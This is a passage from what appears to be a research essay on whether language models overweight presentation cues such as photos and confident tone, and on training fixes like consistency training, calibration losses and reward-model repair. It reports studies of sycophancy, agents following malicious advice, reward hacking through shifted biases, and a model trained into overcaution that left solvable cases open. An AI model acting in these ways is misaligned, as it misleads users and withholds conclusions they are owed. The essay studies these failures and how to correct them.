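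The warehouse photo can lower belief for the same reason. Suppose a tenant's lawyer claims that the wiring caused the fire and has had full access to the site. If the claim is true, the lawyer has an 80% chance of finding a burnt cable. If it is false, the lawyer has a 10% chance of finding something that looks like one. The lawyer would certainly submit either find, and submits the summer photo after finding nothing. A file with only the photo then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.90, or 0.22, so a reader who gave the claim a probability of 0.20 should lower it to about 0.05. This drop is due entirely to the missing cable. The same photo from a passer-by with no access to the cables would not justify lowering the probability.

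A model therefore has to account for what the speaker wants, what they could have shown, and whether they would have shown it. As Barnett and colleagues point out, a speaker who expects this reasoning may also hold back the strongest argument to seem neutral. Because speakers can adapt in this way, no fixed table of ratios would stay correct for long.

### Do models move when they shouldn't?

The third premise is true for some cues and some models. It is well supported for cues that are plainly irrelevant to the task, such as an invented date that led judges to prefer a story. The plausible explanations in JUPE also made most judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The support is weaker for images, which changed many judges' labels, but not towards what the images showed. It is also weaker for storytelling style, which barely affected verdicts on quarrels. Strong general-purpose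 models rarely break the conjunction rule.

Most of these experiments recorded choices rather than probabilities, which leaves a gap in the argument. In the example of the confident speakers, a judge that moves from 0.50 to 0.57 is right and one that moves to 0.80 is badly wrong, but both would always pick the confident claim over an otherwise equal hedged one. A test that counts choices can't distinguish them, so it can show that a cue moves a model but not that the model gives it too much weight. The exception is a cue whose likelihood ratio is exactly 1, because any consistent movement is then an error. To tell whether a model overweights a confident tone or a claimed credential, a developer needs the model's probabilities and an estimate of how informative the cue is.

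### The risk of overcorrection

Even where a model gives a cue too much weight, the fourth step follows only if discounting the cue does less harm than overweighting it. One danger is discounting the same cue twice. Suppose a model already gives confident wording the correct ratio of 1.33. A developer who hasn't measured this tells the model to be wary of confident speakers, and it halves the ratio to 0.67. A confident claim that began at 0.50 then falls to 0.40, when it should have risen to 0.57. This can easily happen when one team trains a model, another writes its instructions and a third sets the threshold for acting on its answers. Developers can avoid the problem by measuring the ratio that the complete system assigns to the cue and correcting only the excess.

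A general suspicion of vivid material would also penalise true reports of vivid events. Fires, assaults and famines are dramatic even when the person describing them is not trying to persuade anyone, and the best evidence of them is often a shocking photo or a first-hand account. If judges mark such material down, honest witnesses will learn to leave out the sights and sounds they remember, including some that could have helped an investigator check their accounts.

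The harm could be most serious for people who report violence or abuse. Mock jurors tend to believe a distressed victim more readily than a calm one, which is unfair to calm victims, but a model that overcorrects would be unfair to distressed ones. Suppose 70% of people who truthfully report an assault sound distressed, and so do 70% of people who make a report up. Distress and calm then each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a model that marks distressed reports down would undervalue 70% of the true ones.

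Emotional sentences can also contain factual claims. "I was terrified when he locked the door" includes the claim that he locked the door, which investigators may be able to check. The fear may be evidence too, if the question is whether the man threatened the speaker. A model that discounts properly would remove only the extra belief that comes from the forceful wording, and would still count the claim about the door and whatever the fear indicates.

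The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice makes a listener give a speaker too little credibility. Overcorrecting for vividness could have a similar result without any prejudice in the developer, if some groups describe their experiences more emotionally than others. An average over all speakers would hide this, so a developer should check whether the model believes true reports from each group equally often.

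### Excluding the cue

Courts have long had to deal with fact-finders who may give evidence too much weight. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence, such as gruesome photos, if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its probative value. The rule applies to evidence with some value, since a separate rule already bars irrelevant evidence. Because the danger must substantially outweigh that value, the jury hears the evidence in a close case.

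The table of judges shows when to exclude the speaker's wording. A judge that moves to 0.57 and 0.33 uses the wording well and should see it, but one that moves to 0.80 and 0.20 should not, unless someone can teach it to move less. Exclusion gives up the small gain of 0.012 to avoid the larger loss, so it suits a judge that can't correct for the cue. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which covers only judges that update correctly.

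A court can sometimes admit the probative part of a piece of evidence and exclude the rest. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the government charged a man under a law that bars people convicted of serious crimes from possessing guns. He offered to concede that he had such a conviction so that the jury would not hear that it was for a violent assault. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the offer, because the concession proved the same point with less risk of prejudice. The Court also said that prosecutors may normally prove their case with evidence of their choice, partly because a bare list of concessions can leave a jury without a coherent account of events.

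A developer could apply the same idea by replacing a graphic photo with a plain description of the facts it establishes. But whoever writes the description has to recognise those facts, which is the hard part of the original task. Removing all pictures would lose the security footage, and rewriting every message in a neutral tone would lose the hedges, as Kwon's memory systems did.

A court can't make a juror forget a photo, but a developer can give one copy of a model the complete file and another copy the file without the photo. If the two probabilities differ by more than the photo could justify, the developer can use the one produced without it. This takes roughly twice the computation and still requires an estimate of how much the photo should change the probability. For a cue that is irrelevant to the task, such as the date on a short story, the estimate is easy and the developer can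 leave the cue out.

### Human judgement as a target

Wan and colleagues suggest another aim, which is for models to judge credibility more as people do, for example when assessing scientific references. The suggestion has some merit. People learned to ask who wrote a text and what it cites through long experience with unreliable sources. Users can also more easily predict and challenge a model that applies standards they recognise.

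But people's reactions also include the errors that this argument is meant to remove. A model that copied the students in the celebrity experiment would rate both "alive" and "dead" as more believable beside a photo, and it can't be right to raise both. The standards people accept on reflection would be a better target than their first reactions. Few people would defend the photo's effect once they saw that it worked for both claims, but most would still defend checking a reference, because they value the support it gives the claim.

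A model's predictions about what persuades people can also be useful. A lawyer preparing for a trial might ask how likely it is that the wiring caused the fire, and then how likely a typical juror would think it is. If the summer photo sways jurors, it should affect only the second answer. A good model might estimate the probability at 0.43 and predict that jurors would put it at 0.60. A teacher, a fact-checker or a public health agency could ask similar questions.

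Tests that score a model by its agreement with people's verdicts don't separate judging the facts from predicting how people will judge them. A model can score well by giving the juror's answer to a question about the fire. Asking a model to predict people's reactions may also change only how readily it says yes, as happened when Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the role of an outside observer. A developer who wants both abilities should test them separately, the first against the facts and the second against people's responses.

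### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published descriptions of how their models should behave, and both cover part of the first premise. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude should also avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The document extends honesty to Claude's own thinking, which includes continually tracking the truth and not deceiving itself.

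The same passage limits how Claude may persuade others. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and arguments, and appeal to emotion where the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This rule nearly matches the distinction between probative and non-probative cues, and it allows vivid or emotional material that bears on the question. The rule covers Claude's influence on other people's beliefs, and the section on honesty gives no matching instruction about photos, stories or confident tone in the messages Claude reads, though a model whose uncertainty rested on evidence and sound reasoning would have to discount them.

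OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. One of the spec's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The model should also approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) says the previous version, from August, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

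Being truthful about uncertainty is a weaker requirement than being calibrated. If a model becomes 60% confident in a wiring fire after seeing the summer photo and reports 60%, its report is truthful, but the evidence supports only 43%. Anthropic's wording covers this error because it ties the uncertainty itself to evidence. OpenAI's default of objectivity might cover it too, depending on whether a model that gives weight to an irrelevant photo still counts as objective. Either norm has an effect only if training changes how the model responds to the photo, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

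## Training models to weigh evidence rather than presentation

A developer can train a model to stop overweighting presentation by targeting either invariance or calibration. Under invariance, the model gives the same answer to both versions of a matched pair. Under calibration, it updates on a cue only as far as the cue's likelihood ratio warrants. The summer photo of the warehouse should change nothing under either target. If confident witnesses are right more often, a witness's confidence should affect the model's belief under calibration but not under invariance.

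### What each target rewards

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from what the developer wants. If ℓ is the model's log-odds on a claim, a simple loss for invariance is

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_{\text{cue}}-\ell_{\text{plain}})^2\big]$$

The average runs over matched pairs, and the loss is 0 when the cue never changes the answer. A loss for calibration subtracts the shift that the cue deserves, where LR is its likelihood ratio:

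$$L_{\text{cal}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_{\text{cue}}-\ell_{\text{plain}}-\ln \mathrm{LR})^2\big]$$

An invariance loss penalizes correct updates on any cue that carries information. The security footage should shift the log-odds by about 3, so a model that responds correctly has a loss of about 9. Training for invariance to all pictures would teach it to ignore the footage. The loss also doesn't measure accuracy, since it is 0 for a model that answers 0.20 to everything and for one that gives the same wrong answer with and without the cue. However, the developer can compute it without knowing the right answers.

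Calibration requires the likelihood ratio, which developers seldom know. They can avoid estimating it by training on claims whose truth they do know, with the Brier penalty as the loss. Given enough examples, this penalty is lowest when the model weights each cue by how well it predicts truth in the training data. If those data are unrepresentative, the weights will be wrong elsewhere. For example, if developers attach confident wording mostly to false claims, to teach the model to resist it, the model will learn to distrust confident people, including honest ones. Even a representative training set goes out of date when people change how they write.

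### Consistency training

Consistency training aims for invariance. The developer first records the model's answer y to a plain prompt, then trains the model to give that answer when the prompt also contains a cue. The most common version uses the loss that *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes, for a single cued prompt, as

$$L=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{cue}})$$

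Here π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to y. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to repeat its original answer.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a question the same way whether or not the user said they preferred a wrong answer. One method matched the model's words, and the other matched its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. In a preliminary test on the small model Gemma 2 2B, copying activations from the prompt without the user's preference into the prompt with it raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. The two training methods reduced agreement with users about equally well, including in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neither reduced accuracy on questions without a stated preference. Training on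 answers written by an older model worked less well than training on the model's own answers.

The users in that training were always wrong, so the results can't show what happens when a user is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* by training Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods on the same 1,213 questions. Two were the methods that Irpan and colleagues compared. The third, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), matches the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token. The fourth rewards the model for choosing the suggested answer equally often with and without the suggestion.

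All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions by about as much. On questions that a model answered wrongly on its own, it had originally followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

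Whether this is a fault depends on how often users are right. In the training data, the suggestion was correct for 239 of the 1,213 questions, or about 20%. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time if every question had four options, so the suggestions were slightly worse than guesses and a model was right to disregard them. Real users are probably better informed. A user who is right 60% of the time names a given option in 60% of cases when it is correct and in about 13% when it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If a model has no idea of the answer, the suggestion should raise its confidence in that option from 25% to 60%. A model trained to ignore suggestions would lose that information.

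Gupta and colleagues tried to teach models to distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones by changing the target answers. One variant shifted the target towards the suggested option, as if the user were right with a fixed probability. Another used the answer key to correct the target whenever the suggestion was right. Neither made the models selective, because both preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions only by also preserving more of the influence of wrong ones.

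The training also generalised poorly. Every training suggestion came before the question, and training had much less effect when the suggestion came after the answer options. When the suggestion was at the end of the prompt, the methods that match activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Training also had less effect on five other kinds of cue, including an irrelevant fact and an irrelevant argument, than on the trained cue. Training on words barely changed Llama's response to those other cues.

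An internal test suggests this is because training weakened the cue's influence without removing the pathway that carries it. Before training, a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carried that influence to the answer. After training, resetting those heads to their values on the plain prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers.

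These were small models that answered with a single letter, and the cue used in training was a user's opinion, not a photo or a confident tone. The method also depends on the model already behaving well. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by David Africa and Arathi Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

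Another approach is to train models both to resist wrong arguments and to accept right ones. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) tested models on a balanced set of cases in which another speaker argued either for a wrong answer when the model's was right, or for a right answer when the model's was wrong. Training only on resistance protected right answers but made the models reject good corrections too. Training only on acceptance had the opposite effect. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy, and data from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters also improved a 70-billion-parameter model. In two-model teams, training on both made the result depend less on which model spoke first.

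Balancing the cases may not be enough. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which supervised training, which only shows a model the desired reply, did not teach it when to accept persuasion. Preference optimisation, which contrasts a better reply with a worse one, can teach this. They also cite work in which a model learned from suggestions that were right half the time and received a reward only for correct answers. It maintained its performance when the suggestion was right. Unlike consistency training, both methods use a training signal that depends on whether following the speaker was a mistake.

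Agents need the same skill when they receive advice during a task. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download, choosing a genuine bargain or picking a code change that fixed a vulnerability. GPT-5, which had the answers, gave the agents either helpful or malicious advice. Without advice, they succeeded about 70% of the time. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9.

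The agents could often tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the action behind malicious advice at −0.47 on average and the action behind helpful advice at 0.54. They therefore failed partly because they didn't use a judgement they could make. Similarly, models in an earlier experiment could spot an impossible statistic on its own but seldom questioned it in a message thread.

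Robinson and colleagues addressed this with a program around the model that they call a vigilance harness. It doesn't change the model's weights. In separate conversations, the model extracts the recommended action from the advice, rates that action without seeing the advice, and chooses an action of its own. The advisor's wording therefore can't affect the rating. A formula then updates λ, the trust in the advisor, from the rating v. If λ starts at 0.5 and v is positive, the value after one piece of advice is

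$$\lambda=0.5+\frac{v^2}{4}$$

When the advisor and the agent choose different actions, the harness follows the advisor only if λ exceeds the agent's estimated ability, τ. If τ is 0.7, the rating has to be above 0.89. Advice with the average helpful rating of 0.54 gives a λ of 0.57, so the harness rejects it.

The harness's strictness raised success by 36.4 points under malicious advice but lowered it by 17.2 points under helpful advice. Adding these changes to the original effects of the advice leaves agents about 4 points below their unadvised performance with a malicious advisor and about 3 points above it with a helpful one. Agents would have done nearly as well by ignoring every advisor. On these averages, the harness beats unrestricted advice only if at least about a third of advisors are malicious, though one virus may do far more harm than one missed bargain. A sentence warning that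 the advice might be manipulative was less effective, raising success by 18.1 points under malicious advice and lowering it by 15.6 under helpful advice. All of these figures are rough because there were only four web tasks and ten of each other kind.

### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Training a model to be calibrated requires knowing how far each piece of evidence should move its beliefs. For some artificial tasks, a program can calculate this. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model chooses one of three flights for a user and then sees which one the user preferred. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about each.

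Earlier researchers had trained two copies of Gemma 2 9B for this task. They trained the first to imitate the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule, including those that turned out to be wrong, and the second to give the user's actual choice. On new cases, the first copy matched the program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the second and about a third for the original model. This measure favours the first copy because it was trained to imitate the program, but the comparison still shows that training on correct answers did not teach the same reasoning.

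A likely reason is that correct answers reflect information the model couldn't have had. If a user's first choice was both the cheapest flight and the shortest, it doesn't show whether the user cares about price or time. The program's recommendation depends only on that evidence, while the user's next choice depends on the hidden preference. This unpredictable variation in users' choices should average out with unlimited examples, but when examples are limited, the program's recommendations are a less noisy training signal.

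Tsvilodub and colleagues then examined the models' internal activations with linear probes, simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from them. Beliefs about the user's preferences were easier to read from the copy that had imitated the program than from the copy trained on actual choices. Inserting a different belief into the imitating copy changed its recommendations in the direction the belief implied, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.52 for the other copy. The lower figure rose to 0.61 when the inserted belief came from the imitating copy, so only some of the advantage transferred with the belief.

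The phrase "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" comes from a further test. The researchers used the exact formula to turn the beliefs they had read from each model into recommendations. For the copy that had imitated the program, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%. That model was already using its beliefs almost as well as the formula did, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. For the other copy, agreement rose by 9 points, so its beliefs contained useful information that it wasn't using. A model can fit the description and still have incorrect beliefs, for example if it gives the summer photo a likelihood ratio of 2 and then calculates perfectly.

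None of this shows that the training carries over from numbers to prose. The flight task states every feature as a number, and the program is given the exact rule by which preferences produce choices. With a witness's report, the hard step is estimating the likelihood ratio, and Tsvilodub and colleagues leave other tasks to future work. A developer could train a model on written reports generated from invented worlds with known rates. Confident witnesses would be right more often in only some of these worlds, and the prompt would include the witnesses' records. A model that imitated the Bayesian answer across many such worlds would have to learn when confidence matters, because no fixed weight would work in all of them.

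The closest result on prose comes from accident reports. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to investigate aviation, rail, shipping and other incidents. The model requests items from a case file, then either states a cause or says that the evidence is insufficient. Its teacher, GPT-6 Sol, could see the official findings, including some that the cause could not be determined. Before training, 97% of the model's answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. Afterwards, 35% did. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases but overstated its evidence in 91% of its answers.

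The trained model had also become too cautious, leaving 93.5% of the unresolved cases open but closing only 44.9% of the solvable ones. Further training that rewarded only correctly deciding whether to close a case or leave it open lowered the first figure to 85.4% and raised the second to 81.2%. If every answer counts as one decision or the other, d′ (the ability to tell solvable cases from unresolved ones) rose from about 1.4 to 1.9, and c (the bias toward leaving cases open) fell from about 0.8 to 0.1.

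The source of a case often predicts the answer. Most aviation cases from one US agency remained unresolved, while most cases from the transport and chemical-safety boards did not. A rule that used only the source had a balanced accuracy of 83.0%, almost the same as the fully trained model's 83.3%. Within each source, where that rule can score only 50%, the model averaged 74.1%, so it had learned more than the link between source and answer. On new kinds of case its balanced accuracy was 67.0%, which suggests that some of the skill transferred but much of it did not.

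### When one bias replaces another

Developers may instead try to remove a bias from the reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how this can move the bias to another feature. They trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

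An invented example shows how a penalty on length can promote confidence. In a standard form of this training, the best policy multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is its reward and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose β is 1 and three answers begin equally likely:

| Answer | Reward | Share after training | Reward with length penalty | Share after training |
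|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and hedged | 1 | 9% | 1 | 21% |
| Long and hedged | 3 | 67% | 1 | 21% |
| Short and confident | 2 | 24% | 2 | 58% |

The confident answer earns the same reward in both cases and becomes the most common answer only because the long answer's reward falls. Hedges also make answers longer, which may strengthen the effect. At the lower of the two penalties that Lamparth and colleagues used, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.4 points.

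Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers would not reveal this. In the example, the test would correctly show that the reward for length had fallen and the reward for confidence hadn't changed. The problem appears only when a model trained on the new reward starts writing different answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed answers alone can separate a successful repair from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out substitution, though some may still have worked. They recommend optimising answers against the repaired reward, starting from at least two different models, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

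### Looking for hidden features first

If suppressing one feature shifts the pressure to others, it helps to know what the others are. Counterfactual examples like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues require someone to name the feature first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the features. The model reads a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer and suggests which feature led the reward model to score them differently. Another model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the first answer's score rises and the second's falls, the suggestion becomes an example of a good explanation for further training.

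He et al. identified six suspicious features for a reward model built on Mistral 7B, including polished language, assertive wording, padding and precise statements of uncertainty. They added such features to answers that people had rejected, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. Its score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted examples added only about 2.5 points beyond that. For two other reward models, the advantage over ordinary data was 3.1 and 0.4 points.

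If a feature appears only in rejected answers, the method could also teach the reward model to penalise that feature. This is risky for statements of uncertainty. In one example, the rewritten answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" with no basis, which a reward model should not reward. But a model that penalised all such statements would also mark down answers that give a well-founded margin of error, so the training data should also include good answers with the feature.

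Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, avoid naming features at all. They estimate how giving more weight to each training comparison would change a reward model's errors on a benchmark, then retrain it with new weights on the same data. The benchmark varies length and formatting separately from correctness. Results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model were:

| Comparison | Original accuracy | After reweighting |
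|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Wrong answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in every row. The gap between the top and bottom rows fell from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. The middle row shows that it didn't get better at judging content, so most of the 14-point loss in the top row came from losing a shortcut that had happened to give the right answer. That is still a loss of accuracy for a developer whose data really do contain better-formatted correct answers. A version with more detailed targets gained less in the bottom row (10.2 points) but also lost less in the top row (5.6 points).

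### Leaving the weights alone

Developers can also intervene while a model is running. Warnings in the prompt did little for the judges in JUPE, while Hu and colleagues' check for direct support helped partly by making models accept less. Activation steering changes the model's internal state instead. The developer finds the average difference v between its activations under two contrasting prompts and subtracts a multiple of that difference:

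$$h'=h-\alpha v$$

Here h is the original activation and α sets the steering strength. One pair of prompts in *CogBias* concerned vivid events. Both prompts contained the statement that such events are easy to recall, but only one included a warning that ease of recall is an unreliable guide to frequency. Averaged over two models, steering reduced the bias score by 28% for this family of biases and by 26% to 30% for the others.

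Much of this reduction in bias may come from disturbing the model in general. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked nearly as well on another. Steering against this family lowered Qwen's average score on other tasks by 10.8 points, although Llama lost less than one point. The test for this family measured whether the order of two options changed the model's choice, so it doesn't show that steering reduces the influence of vivid stories.

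Another option is to have the model estimate likelihoods and leave the updating to a formula. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared this with free-form updating, in which a model reads search results and revises its probability and a written summary of the evidence. In the formula method, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. A program then took the logarithm of the ratio of the two ratings, multiplied it by a factor below 1 because search results often repeat one another, and added it to the prior log-odds.

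For example, ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 8.5/2.5, or 3.4, after adding 0.5 to each so that a rating of 0 doesn't produce an infinite ratio. With the best factor, 0.35, this result would move a forecast from 50% to only about 61%.

The explicit method did worse than free-form updating on 80 questions. Free-form updating scored 70.4 on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The best explicit version scored 65.7, and the starting forecasts scored 63.1. These scores correspond to Brier penalties of about 0.088, 0.117 and 0.136, so the explicit method achieved roughly 40% of the improvement that free-form updating did. Murphy had also chosen the factor on the same questions, which should have favoured the explicit method. Asking a model directly for the logarithm of the ratio did even worse, producing inflated values that often had the wrong sign.

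Explicit estimates may still help developers check a model. If the model rates the summer photo as equally typical of a wiring fire and any other fire, but its forecast rises when the photo is included, the developer has found an inconsistency. The developer can still take the forecast from the free-form method and use the ratings to flag cases for review.

### A plan for testing a trained model

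To decide whether to release a model trained to disregard irrelevant photos, a developer can run the basic test, which uses matched pairs in separate conversations, with a control edit, and measures the average shift in log-odds. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, 400 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.1, and 1,600 give about 0.05. The photo should appear beside both true and false claims, and both before and after the question, because consistency training often worked only in the trained position.

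The developer also needs cases in which the model should change its answer. Some can add evidence of known strength, such as the neighbour's report with a ratio of 3. For long files, where nobody knows the ratios, Bi and colleagues remove the items that support a conclusion from one copy and the same number of other items from another. The second copy is a control, since a model might stop closing cases merely because the file is shorter. Before training, the model closed cases 6 points less often when the supporting items were missing than when the other items were. For their first trained model, the difference was 26 points.

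To test whether the lesson generalises, the developer should keep whole types of cue out of training, such as trivial details or an invented date, and not just use new photos. Measuring how much these cues affect the model's answers before and after training also helps show whether the model now relies more on another cue. At least one test should make a cue informative. For example, the prompt could include a record of a neighbour's past reports in which "definitely" was three times as common in true reports as in false ones.

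To check for stubbornness, a simulated user challenges right and wrong answers, sometimes with sound reasons and sometimes with faulty ones. Invented results for two trained models show why the developer needs all of these tests:

| Test | Correct result | Before training | Stubborn model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from an irrelevant photo | 0 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Shift from an irrelevant cue absent from training | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
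| Shift from a report with a ratio of 3 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| Shift from "definitely" with a ratio of 3 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers corrected after sound reasons | 100% | 80% | 30% | 78% |
| Right answers given up after faulty reasons | 0% | 40% | 8% | 12% |

The stubborn model would rank first on the photo test alone, and it also abandons the fewest correct answers. But its d′ in the last two rows is 0.9, down from 1.1 before training, while the selective model's is 1.9. Training has mainly raised the stubborn model's criterion for changing an answer.

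A model that habitually favors one option can also look resistant to suggestion. Gupta and colleagues found that, after one kind of consistency training, Gemma answered D to 54% of plain questions, which made it look resistant to suggestions of A, B or C. Shuffling the options, or asking for probabilities instead of letters, would expose this habit.

The developer should repeat the tests after any later training, even training unrelated to evidence. When Gupta and colleagues briefly trained their repaired Gemma models on ordinary instructions, the models lost 19% to 45% of their improvement. The original model's tendency to follow suggestions also rose by a similar amount, so ordinary training can make a model sensitive to a cue again without undoing the repair.
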